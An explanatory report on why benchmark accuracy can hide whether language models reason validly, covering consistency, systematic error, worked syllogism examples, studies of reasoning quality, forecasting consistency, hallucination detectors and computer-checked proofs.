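# Valid reasoning and consistently biased reasoning in AI evaluation: why accuracy alone can mislead

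## What accuracy, consistency, bias and validity mean

In AI evaluation, accuracy is the share of test questions that a system answers correctly. Developers, regulators and buyers use it to compare large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Accuracy is an outcome-only metric, meaning that it measures whether the final answers are correct, but not how the model reached them or whether it would give the same answers again. To describe a model's reasoning and consistency, evaluators have borrowed words from logic and from metrology, the science of measurement, and some of those words have changed meaning.

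### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a set of test items and a procedure for grading the responses. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model picks from several possible answers, and a short program compares its pick with an answer key. Open-ended items, such as a request to summarise a contract, have many acceptable responses, so a program can't grade them against a key. Evaluators often grade these with a judge model, a language model that grades or labels another model's output, usually against a written rubric. Judge models also make mistakes. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to check a judge model's grades against human judgments on a representative sample.

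A model that answers 150 of 200 items correctly has an accuracy of 75%. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, describes the usual headline figure as "the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items" and points out that it can be used to measure two different things. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these 200 items. Generalized accuracy, which is harder to estimate and carries more uncertainty, is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

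Language models generate text partly by chance. They draw each piece of text from a range of likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Evaluators therefore often put each item to the model several times and then have to decide how to combine the attempts. Suppose a model answers an item correctly in two of five attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other three. Averaging the attempts gives it 0.4 of a point, and a majority vote gives it zero. A rule called pass@k, which awards the point if any attempt succeeds, gives it the full point. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the choice of rule changes what the benchmark measures.

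Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside the answer. The trace gives evaluators something to examine besides the outcome. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) distinguishes reasoning performance, which is how often and how efficiently a system reaches the right conclusions, from reasoning behaviour, which is how it reaches them. A trace is only partial evidence of behaviour. *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025) stresses that nothing guarantees the written steps match the computation that produced the answer. Evaluators who call a trace valid are therefore describing only the written steps.

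### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. The definition leaves open whether the premises are in fact true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* has an example about toasters, which runs roughly as follows:

- Every toaster is made of gold.
- Everything made of gold is a time-travel device.
- So every toaster is a time-travel device.

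All three statements are false, but the argument is valid because anyone who accepted the two premises would have to accept the conclusion. It is unsound because its premises are false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is always true.

An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true, which is easier to overlook. The logic course text *Philosophy 112* gives this example: some ducks are birds, and no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. The argument is invalid because the first premise covers only some ducks. If the rest were mammals, both premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false.

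Logicians test an argument's validity by looking for a counterexample, an interpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. One counterexample is enough to show that the argument is invalid. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the criterion formally: a conclusion C follows from premises P₁, …, Pₙ if and only if C is true under every interpretation of the symbols that makes all the premises true. Because validity depends only on an argument's form, researchers can build tests from invented creatures. If a puzzle stipulates that every lorpus is a numpus, that premise counts as true within the puzzle and world knowledge doesn't help, so evaluators need only check whether the steps follow.

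Applied to a reasoning trace, validity means that each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. Not everyone in AI research uses the word this way. Lawrence and Maasch call a step valid when the system has applied one of its own rules exactly, whichever rule it is, and they reserve the question of whether the rule is true for soundness. The difference is not a quibble. Consider a pupil who simplifies the fraction 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right. The rule is nonsense, as 12/24 shows: striking out the two twos again leaves 1/4, and the right answer is 1/2. If the pupil applies the rule without fail, the work is valid in Lawrence and Maasch's sense. It is invalid in the logician's sense, because nothing in arithmetic licenses the step, and the logician's sense is the one that applies from here on. (Evaluators also speak of "construct validity",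 meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. That is a property of tests and has nothing to do with arguments.)

### Three kinds of internal consistency

Internal consistency is how well a model's answers agree with one another. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research on consistency from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition, and some of the definitions in use contradict each other. Still, most of what evaluators measure is agreement across repeated, reworded or logically linked questions.

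Agreement across repeats is the simplest form of consistency to test. The evaluator sends the same prompt many times and counts how often the answers match. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) uses the term "randomness inconsistency" for such failures. The temperature setting matters because a high temperature makes a model produce wordings it normally wouldn't, and Novikova and colleagues warn that the result can look more erratic than the model's ordinary behaviour.

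To test agreement across rewordings, the evaluator changes a prompt's phrasing but keeps its meaning. "Which city is the capital of Australia?" and "Name Australia's capital" should get the same answer. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such measure, from a benchmark called DefAn, that compares a model's responses to up to 15 paraphrases of a single prompt. A model can pass the repetition test and fail this one. The experiments in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) removed random sampling, so any change in the answer had to come from the wording. Even so, up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after paraphrasing, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers. Only the second figure can include a switch from one wrong answer to another, which makes the model inconsistent without changing its accuracy.

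Logical consistency concerns questions that differ in meaning but constrain each other's answers. The survey by Novikova and colleagues lists several such constraints. Under negation, a model that accepts a statement should reject its denial. Under symmetry, a model that judges sentence A to mean the same as sentence B should judge B to mean the same as A. Under transitivity, a model that accepts that all sparrows are birds and that all birds are animals should accept that all sparrows are animals.

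None of these tests requires an answer key. A model passes all of them if it names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, under every phrasing, and also answers that Canberra is not the capital. Novikova and colleagues note that a model "may be internally consistent but factually incorrect". *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that several of the models most consistent under rewording often had low accuracy.

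### Systematic and random error

Consistency is the degree to which answers agree with each other. Their departures from the truth can be systematic or random, as two bathroom scales illustrate. When a person who weighs exactly 70 kilos steps on the first scale five times, it reads 72 each time, so it has a systematic error of two kilos and no random error. The second scale reads 69, 71.5, 68, 70.5 and 71. It has random error, but its five readings average exactly 70.

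The standard definitions come from the vocabulary of the JCGM, the international committee responsible for guides on measurement. Systematic error is the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, while random error is the part that varies unpredictably. Systematic error can therefore change in size. A scale that reads 3% too heavy is off by 1.5 kilos for a 50-kilo adult and by 3 kilos for a 100-kilo adult, but the error is still systematic because anyone who knows the percentage can calculate it in advance.

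Averaging more readings brings the second scale's result closer to the true weight but does not help the first, which will keep reading 72. The first scale's owner can correct it by subtracting two kilos, but can only discover the error by putting something of known weight on the scale. Nutrition researchers face the same problem with questionnaires. *Types of Measurement Error*, from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, describes how people who eat a lot tend to under-report their intake, while people who eat little tend to over-report it. Asking them again on other days evens out the daily variation in what they eat but does not remove that distortion. Only an independent reference, such as a biological marker of true intake, can reveal it.

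Systematic error can also occur in multiple-choice answers, although they are categories rather than quantities such as weight. The terminology of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, covers such results under *systematic examination error*. In its example, the correct category is B. One round of 29 examinations gives B eight times, C nine times, D eight times and E four times; another gives B 16 times, C nine times and E four times. The wrong results C and E are systematic because they recur, whereas D appears only in the first round. For a language model, then, the direction of an error is the particular wrong answer, or type of wrong answer, that the model keeps giving.

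In this report, "bias" means systematic error, as it does in statistics, rather than social prejudice. A model that treats job applicants differently by ethnicity may well be making a systematic error, but so is a model that favours option A on multiple-choice questions, even though that wrongs nobody. Zheng and colleagues report that models solving logic puzzles often default to answering "false" when uncertain. This habit earns them points on puzzles where the correct answer is "false".

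A consistently biased reasoner applies a faulty rule or preference steadily, so its errors are repeatable and predictable. The pupil with the fractions is an example. Someone who knows the pupil's rule can predict both the wrong answer to 12/24 and the right answer to 16/64.

### Two contrasts

We can compare whether an answer is right with two other properties, one of which is whether the reasoning behind it was valid. The fractions give an example of each combination.

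| | Reasoning valid | Reasoning invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 and gets 1/4 | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| **Answer wrong** | Misreads 16/64 as 16/80, divides both by 16 and gets 1/5 | Strikes out the twos in 12/24 and gets 1/4 |

Valid reasoning from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so the error in the lower left cell must come from something other than the inference. In the table, it comes from a false premise, the misread fraction. An error can also occur between the last step and the reported answer. Zheng and colleagues show a trace in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly derived that a character named Bob is white, but then gave the wrong final answer. The benchmark may also be at fault, because answer keys can contain errors.

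The other property is whether the answer is stable, meaning it stays the same when the evaluator asks again. The evaluator needs several attempts to judge this but doesn't need to read the trace. In the examples below, the model gets five attempts at one question, and only the first counts toward the score.

| | Answer stable | Answer unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | 16/64: 1/4 all five times | 16/64: 1/4, then 1/8, 1/4, 1/6, 1/4 |
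| **First answer wrong** | 12/24: 1/4 all five times | 12/24: 1/4, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 |

Stability and validity are separate properties. The pupil gets the right answer to 16/64 every time, but through an invalid step. Repeating the question would never reveal the error, but asking about a different fraction would. A model may also reason validly on one attempt and invalidly on the next.

Evaluators have begun to report stability alongside accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running every task several times to see whether a system fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. NIST separated these two patterns statistically for a group of models that averaged roughly 83% accuracy on each of two sets of questions, word problems about small tables of data and arguments to classify as valid or invalid. The models' results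 on any single question were more consistent for the table problems than for the arguments, but they varied more from one table problem to another than from one argument to another.

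## Why one accuracy score fits several kinds of reasoner

NIST's two sets of questions had about the same average accuracy, but different patterns of results lay underneath. Accuracy is a count of right answers, and the case against reading much into a count can be set out in four steps:

1. The count leaves out which items the model failed, what it answered instead, whether it would answer the same way again and how it reached its answers.
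2. Different ways of answering can produce the same count.
3. Ways of answering that tie on one mix of questions can separate on another.
4. So an evaluator who has only the count can't infer from it how the model answers, or how well it would do on a different mix.

An accuracy score still estimates how well the model would do on more questions drawn from the same mix, and for some purposes that is enough.

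### What the count leaves out

There are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to get 300 out of 400 questions right, and all of them score 75%. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that evaluators routinely discard item-level results, which show how each question was answered, once they have the totals. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks, uses average scores because item-level results are unavailable for many of them. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, that means one number for about 16,000 questions.

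Totals can also hide movement. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines data from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the total score was 0.68 percentage points. The median change on individual items, counting gains and losses alike, was 6.78 points, or ten times as much. Most of the movement cancelled out. (The 32 pairings share questions and related models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 32.)

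*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several bad ways to reach a right answer: memorisation, a spurious correlation, or a chain of steps whose errors cancel out. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) sort right answers by what the model needed to produce them. A question asking for the name of a fallacy needs only a remembered definition. A question about where Sammy should go to find people, with "populated areas" among the options, needs only an association between words. Other questions require the model to search through intermediate steps, and Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "reasoning" for that search. Benchmarks presented as reasoning tests contain all these kinds of question and give each right answer the same point.

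### Three reasoners with the same score

A made-up test shows how different the reasoners behind one score can be. It consists of 400 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and the task is to label each one "valid" or "invalid". Some conclusions are believable and some are not, which gives four types:

- Valid and believable: all dogs are mammals, all mammals are animals, so all dogs are animals.
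- Valid and unbelievable: all birds can fly, all penguins are birds, so all penguins can fly.
- Invalid and believable: all roses need water, all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers.
- Invalid and unbelievable: all cats need water, all flowers need water, so all cats are flowers.

Three reasoners take the test. The careful reasoner works out whether the conclusion follows, but gets a random quarter of the items wrong. The belief-follower answers "valid" exactly when the conclusion is believable. This is an extreme case of what AI researchers call a content effect and psychologists call belief bias. The yes-sayer answers "valid" every time. The table shows how many answers each gets right, averaged over many sittings for the careful reasoner.

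| Type of syllogism | Items | Careful reasoner | Belief-follower | Yes-sayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 240 | 180 | 240 | 240 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60 | 45 | 0 | 60 |
| Invalid, believable | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 60 | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| **Total** | **400** | **300** | **300** | **300** |

All three score 75%, but only one takes logic into account. The other two do well because 300 of the test's 400 arguments are valid, and in a different but overlapping set of 300, the conclusion is believable if the argument is valid and unbelievable if it is invalid.

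On a second test with 100 items of each type, the careful reasoner still averages 75%. The belief-follower answers only the valid believable and invalid unbelievable items correctly, 200 in all, and falls to 50%. The yes-sayer also falls to 50%, because it answers all 200 valid items correctly and none of the invalid ones.

A little algebra shows how loosely the first score constrains the second. Write a₁ to a₄ for a reasoner's accuracy on the four types, in the order of the table. The first test establishes only that

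0.60a₁ + 0.15a₂ + 0.10a₃ + 0.15a₄ = 0.75.

That is one equation with four unknowns. Accuracy on the second, balanced test is the plain average of the four, and it can be anything from 50% to about 90%. The belief-follower and the yes-sayer both score 50%. A reasoner who gets every item of the three rarer types right but only 140 of the 240 valid believable ones scores about 90%. The first score therefore rules out some results on the balanced test, such as 40% or 95%, but is still compatible with anything from chance to near mastery.

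Repeating the test also separates the reasoners. On any one item, the careful reasoner gives the right answer both times with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, and the wrong answer both times with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, so its two answers match 62.5% of the time. The belief-follower and the yes-sayer always repeat their answers and score 300 every time, while the careful reasoner's total typically varies by eight or nine points from one test to the next. An evaluator who treated consistency as a sign of good reasoning would rank the careful reasoner last.

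### Similar accuracy and different reasoning in real models

Real models don't fit these three types as neatly, so whether models with similar scores reason differently has to be tested. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine fairly small open models on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science and common sense. Each model attempted each problem 16 times. The researchers estimated a model's confidence in each attempt from the probabilities it had assigned to the least likely tenth of the text it wrote. They then pooled all of a model's attempts at a benchmark and kept the most confident 10%, reasoning that right answers reached with low confidence are more likely to be luck. GPT-4o-mini graded each remaining reasoning trace from 1 to 5 on each of internal consistency, the usefulness of its steps, how well the steps flowed and factual accuracy. The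 Filtered Reasoning Score is the average of these grades, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, DS-R1-7B, a small relative of DeepSeek's R1, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math both had 63.6% accuracy, but DS-R1-7B's Filtered Reasoning Score was 16.5 points higher. Rankings across all six benchmarks also differed between the two measures. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average accuracy, 73.5%, but came seventh on reasoning. DS-R1-1.5B came eighth on accuracy, with 42.9%, and second on reasoning.

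The score behind these gaps mixes several things, including whether the final answer is correct. Averaged over the six benchmarks, 77% of DS-R1-7B's most confident attempts ended in the right answer, compared with 50% of Qwen2.5-Math's, and traces that end in wrong answers will tend to contain worse reasoning. The score therefore partly reflects differences in when the models are confident, as well as in how they reason.

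Reasoners with similar accuracy can also differ in tidiness. Pathak and colleagues show a trace in which DS-R1-1.5B has to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 and add 11. It lists some factors, settles on 4, and gets 15. Then it tries prime factors, finds 12, writes that it is confused, repeats the calculation and finally gives the right answer, 23. The judge gave the trace 2 out of 5 on all four qualities. A teacher might well agree, but the prime factorisation is a valid derivation, and the model corrects its own mistake. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning raises the same problem on a larger scale. Its average accuracy was 68.9%, close to DS-R1-7B's 68.2%, but its Filtered Reasoning Score was 18.8 points lower, mainly because its most confident traces kept repeating themselves after they had solved the problem. When the researchers kept the most confident half of the attempts instead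 of the top tenth, the gap shrank to 4.2 points.

The grades are moderately reliable. Ten people graded 500 traces without seeing the judge model's grades, and 78% of their grades were within one point of the model's. A one-point margin is loose on a five-point scale, and only one person graded each trace, so there is no measure of how often people would have agreed with each other.

Models with similar accuracy still differ in reasoning quality without the confidence filter. Among pairs within three points in accuracy, the average gap in reasoning quality was about four times the gap in accuracy. Part of that ratio comes from how the pairs were selected, since pairs chosen for being close on one measure will usually be further apart on any other. The study is good evidence that models with nearly equal accuracy can write traces of quite different quality. It is weaker evidence about validity,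 because validity is only one part of the quality grade.

### Reasoning zombies

Lawrence and Maasch go further in a position paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference. They argue that right answers can't establish that any reasoning took place, because reasoning is a process and an answer is only its product. They define the process as selecting rules and applying them, step by step, to existing beliefs and new evidence. They call a system that produces reasoning-like output without a mechanism for valid steps a "reasoning zombie", after the philosopher's zombie, an imagined being that behaves like a conscious person but has no inner experience.

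Lawrence and Maasch treat a perfect reasoning zombie, which would match a real reasoner in every circumstance, as purely theoretical, but they argue that imperfect ones already exist. An imperfect zombie can get the same score as a real reasoner on one benchmark, but some other set of questions would reveal the difference, much as the balanced test does for the belief-follower.

For Lawrence and Maasch, valid reasoning requires only that a rule be executed exactly, whether or not the rule is true. This definition gives odd results for the three reasoners. The belief-follower and the yes-sayer always execute their rules exactly, so their processes are valid but unsound. The careful reasoner has the right rule but fails to execute it on a quarter of the items, so its process is invalid on those items. Lawrence and Maasch openly accept this kind of consequence, saying that even a system that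 picked its rules at random could reason validly. But an evaluator who wants to distinguish the careful reasoner from the other two, and prefer it, has to check both whether a system applies its rule consistently and whether the rule is correct.

### Better tests, higher scores and useful results

Balancing the test helps because it lowers the scores of the belief-follower and the yes-sayer to chance. But it doesn't separate them from each other, and giving the test once can't show whether their errors would recur. Balancing also controls only for features that the test's designer has thought of. Suppose the designer includes 200 valid and 200 invalid syllogisms but overlooks believability, so that 160 of the valid ones have believable conclusions and 160 of the invalid ones have unbelievable conclusions. The yes-sayer still gets 50%, but the belief-follower gets 80%, five points more than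 the careful reasoner.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* argues that accuracy becomes a worse guide to reasoning on complex problems, partly because it is difficult to keep producing problems that are really new. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain style and may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by familiarity. If the test questions themselves were in its training data, it may need only recall. Careful test design does not fully solve the problem either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes Santa Fe Institute research in which models used surface-level shortcuts to solve visual puzzles that had been designed with some care to test reasoning.

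Even a near-perfect score can't rule out a faulty rule that gives the right answer on almost every item in the test. A score of 99% on 400 items rules out only the rules that give the wrong answer on more than four of them. The pupil who strikes out matching digits would get full marks on a test made up of 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, because the trick happens to work on all four. The belief-follower would get 99% on a test of 400 syllogisms if logic and belief conflicted in only four of them. The strength of a near-perfect score as evidence of valid reasoning therefore depends on how many items the test contains on which valid and faulty rules give different answers, and the score doesn't include that information.

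A more practical objection is that only results matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than to explain their successes away. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, partly agrees. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though it works by statistical associations that nobody can spell out. Lawrence and Maasch discuss the objection in their paper and answer "sometimes yes, sometimes no".

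Whether the reasoning process matters seems to depend on whether anyone checks the individual results. A biologist can test a predicted structure in the laboratory, and if the structure is right, it hardly matters how AlphaFold arrived at it. But people mostly use an AI system's answers without checking each one, so they are assuming that the next answers will be as good as the ones on the test. That assumption is safe if the next questions resemble the test questions. Lawrence and Maasch list the situations in which it isn't: a change in the kind of question, rare events, deliberate attacks, and settings such as medicine and policing where errors have serious consequences. In those situations, even someone who cares only about results has a reason to care about the process, because past results no longer predict future ones. Mitchell concludes that users want "the right answer for the right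 reason".

### Computer-checked proofs

The argument doesn't apply in the same way to one kind of outcome, a mathematical proof that a computer checks step by step. The proof is itself a piece of reasoning, so grading the outcome means grading the reasoning.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. The theorem is true, as Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, so a marker who looked only at the conclusion would have given full marks to 621 proofs that a marker who checked the steps would have rejected.

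Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 September 2026. Dozens of agents running its Claude model wrote the proof in 11 days in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. The proof has 13 million lines and includes about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally set priorities but wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. No human referee could read all of it carefully, but none has to, because Lean accepted every step and the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms.

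The objection succeeds here. The argument's first premise was that the outcome leaves out how the model got there, but a checked proof contains everything that bears on whether the conclusion follows. The syllogism test could likewise require a formal proof for each valid argument and a counterexample for each invalid one. The belief-follower and the yes-sayer would then score zero, because they produce only labels.

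The exception has limits. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean's acceptance means that the theorem, as stated in the file, follows from the definitions and axioms that the file uses. It doesn't establish that the statement means what people think it means. To check that, Anthropic ran a program that compared its statement of the theorem with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, though Lean's manual notes that such a comparison is only as good as the trusted statement. The axioms also need checking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a bug, since fixed, to make a nonsense proof appear as checked, although the list of axioms revealed the problem.

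The check also doesn't cover the search that led to the proof. On the third day of the run, one Claude agent dropped a plan after another agent pointed out that it relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions. Agents reviewing each other's work also caught several false statements before anyone tried to prove them. These errors don't weaken the finished proof, but the proof is evidence about only one argument, and how reliably the agents reason elsewhere remains open. Similarly, a model's success rate on a theorem-proving test counts genuine proofs, but it doesn't show which theorems the model failed to prove or whether it would fail on them again. And most of what people ask of AI systems, from summarising a contract to advising a patient, has no formal statement for a program to check.

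In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. Lean has checked a counterexample, which is enough to disprove it. But according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the checked proof takes a different route from the lead paper. It also does not cover the papers' further claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who helped develop the methods behind the lead paper, was delighted with the result but pointed out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the route through those methods had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The conjecture is false either way, but mathematicians or Lean still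 have to check whether the lead paper's own argument is valid.

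## Answers that are consistent and systematically wrong

Few answers come with a proof that a computer can check, and many questions have no answer key either. Evaluators can still look for contradictions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 and the claim that it is larger. The evaluator asks a model about each statement separately, which can turn out in four ways:

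| The model accepts | Correct verdicts | What an evaluator without an answer key can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements | One of two | One verdict is wrong |
| Neither statement | One of two | One verdict is wrong |
| Only "smaller" | Two of two | The verdicts are consistent |
| Only "larger" | None | The verdicts are consistent |

Anyone can tell the last two rows apart when the statements are about numbers, but most people couldn't if they were about a rare disease. Gorbett and colleagues call the last row a flip, and they prove that no number of unlabelled answers can show how common flips are. If the other statement in a pair were the true one, a correct response would become a flip, yet the evaluator would see the same answers. The evaluator can therefore detect an error when answers contradict each other, but can't rule one out when they are consistent.

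Asking more questions doesn't remove the problem. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on comparisons such as which of two US states lies farther east, and looked for loops in the answers (A is east of B, B of C, and C of A). Many of the east–west errors involved negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. All of the mainland United States has negative longitudes, so a model that always misread them the same way would reverse the states' east–west order without producing a loop.

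Consistency can be evidence of accuracy, but it isn't proof. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of questions. It gets both answers right on 60 pairs, contradicts itself on 30, and gets both wrong on 10. Setting aside the contradictions raises the share of fully correct pairs from 60% to 60 out of 70, or 86%. If the model had instead got 35 pairs fully right and 35 fully wrong, the evaluator would still see 70 consistent pairs, but only half of them would be correct.

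### Forecasts that agree with each other

Forecasts can't be graded until the outcomes are known, so consistency checks are especially attractive for them. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models against ten rules of probability. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another is that winning a gold medal can't be more likely than winning a medal. A third is that the probability of A times the probability of B if A happens must equal the probability of both.

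A forecaster who breaks these rules is exposed to arbitrage, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the size of this guaranteed profit. They count a violation when it is at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about opposites on 58% of the questions from forecasting websites. At least one forecast in each of those pairs was flawed, and the check can show this before the outcome is known.

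A forecaster can pass most of the checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues give the example of one that always says 50%. It passes seven of the ten checks, including the rule about opposites. It fails the conditional rule because it gives 50% for two events happening together, when the rule requires 50% of 50%, or 25%. A forecaster can pass all ten by imagining one possible future in full detail, then giving 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. These forecasts are consistent because events in a single possible future can't contradict each other.

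The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and the forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster with the imagined future can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on how much of that future comes true.

Among real models, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the website questions. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, so the choice of check matters a lot. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always saying 50%, and they note that better models may simply be better at both consistency and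 accuracy. They also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by adjusting them to fit particular rules. The adjusted forecasts obeyed those rules better but were not reliably more accurate.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Researchers can count stable errors by asking models factual questions with known answers. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) did this in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, testing 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with several versions of each prompt. They were looking for what they call prompt multiplicity, where overall accuracy hardly changes from one version to the next but the answers to individual questions do.

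Ganesh and colleagues measure how much answers vary across versions of a prompt in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions in a benchmark for which at least two versions produce different answers. Self-consistency for a single question is the probability that two randomly chosen versions produce the same answer. They treat an answer as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. With 20 versions, a model that gives one answer 18 times and another twice has a self-consistency of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, just above the threshold. A split of 17 to three gives about 0.75, which is too low to count as stable.

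Each question then belongs to one of three classes:

- Stable and correct, which the paper calls "prompt-agnostic factuality".
- Stable and wrong, or "prompt-agnostic errors".
- Prompt-dependent, or "randomness". This class includes questions that the model happens to get right with the standard prompt.

The clearest contrast is between TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions. The table gives average accuracy and ambiguity for four of the models.

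| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| OPT-30B | 22.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Llama2-13B-Chat answered about a third of the questions correctly on both Med-HALT and TruthfulQA. On Med-HALT, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points across versions, yet it changed its answer to three in five questions. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable. For example, when asked who first refused to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing Rosa Parks, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Accuracy also overstated how often the models were reliably right.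 It was typically 25–30% on these two benchmarks, but only 15–20% of answers were both stable and correct.

Part of the contrast may come from the method. Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the six example questions at the top of the prompt for TruthfulQA, but shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT. A model that tends to pick option A would change its answers on Med-HALT but not necessarily on TruthfulQA. Comparing two models on the same benchmark avoids this problem. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost equal accuracy on Med-HALT, but the first was about twice as ambiguous.

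### What hallucination detectors detect

A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model presents as fact. Detectors that work without outside information mostly look for signs of uncertainty. Ganesh and colleagues tested four such detectors on three benchmarks, for 12 combinations. For each of the 16 models, they averaged a detector's scores separately for right and wrong answers, and for stable and prompt-dependent answers. Scores differed significantly (at the 5% level) between stable and prompt-dependent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. None of those six involved TruthfulQA, where stable errors were most common.

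Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. That is a little too strong, since six of the 12 results were significant. Averaging over all of a model's answers also discards information that a detector could use on individual answers, and the tests covered only fairly basic detectors. A more direct test would separate stable errors from unstable ones and measure how well detectors find each.

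In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran that test on four models, using trivia and science questions. They took a model's standard answer, sampled 15 more with some randomness, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. This measures agreement across repeats of one prompt, whereas Ganesh and colleagues measured it across different prompts. They then tested how well detectors could tell wrong answers from right ones, using AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

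One of the detectors, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If the answers fall evenly into two groups, the entropy is log 2. If they all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This drop follows almost directly from the definitions, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for showing no variation.

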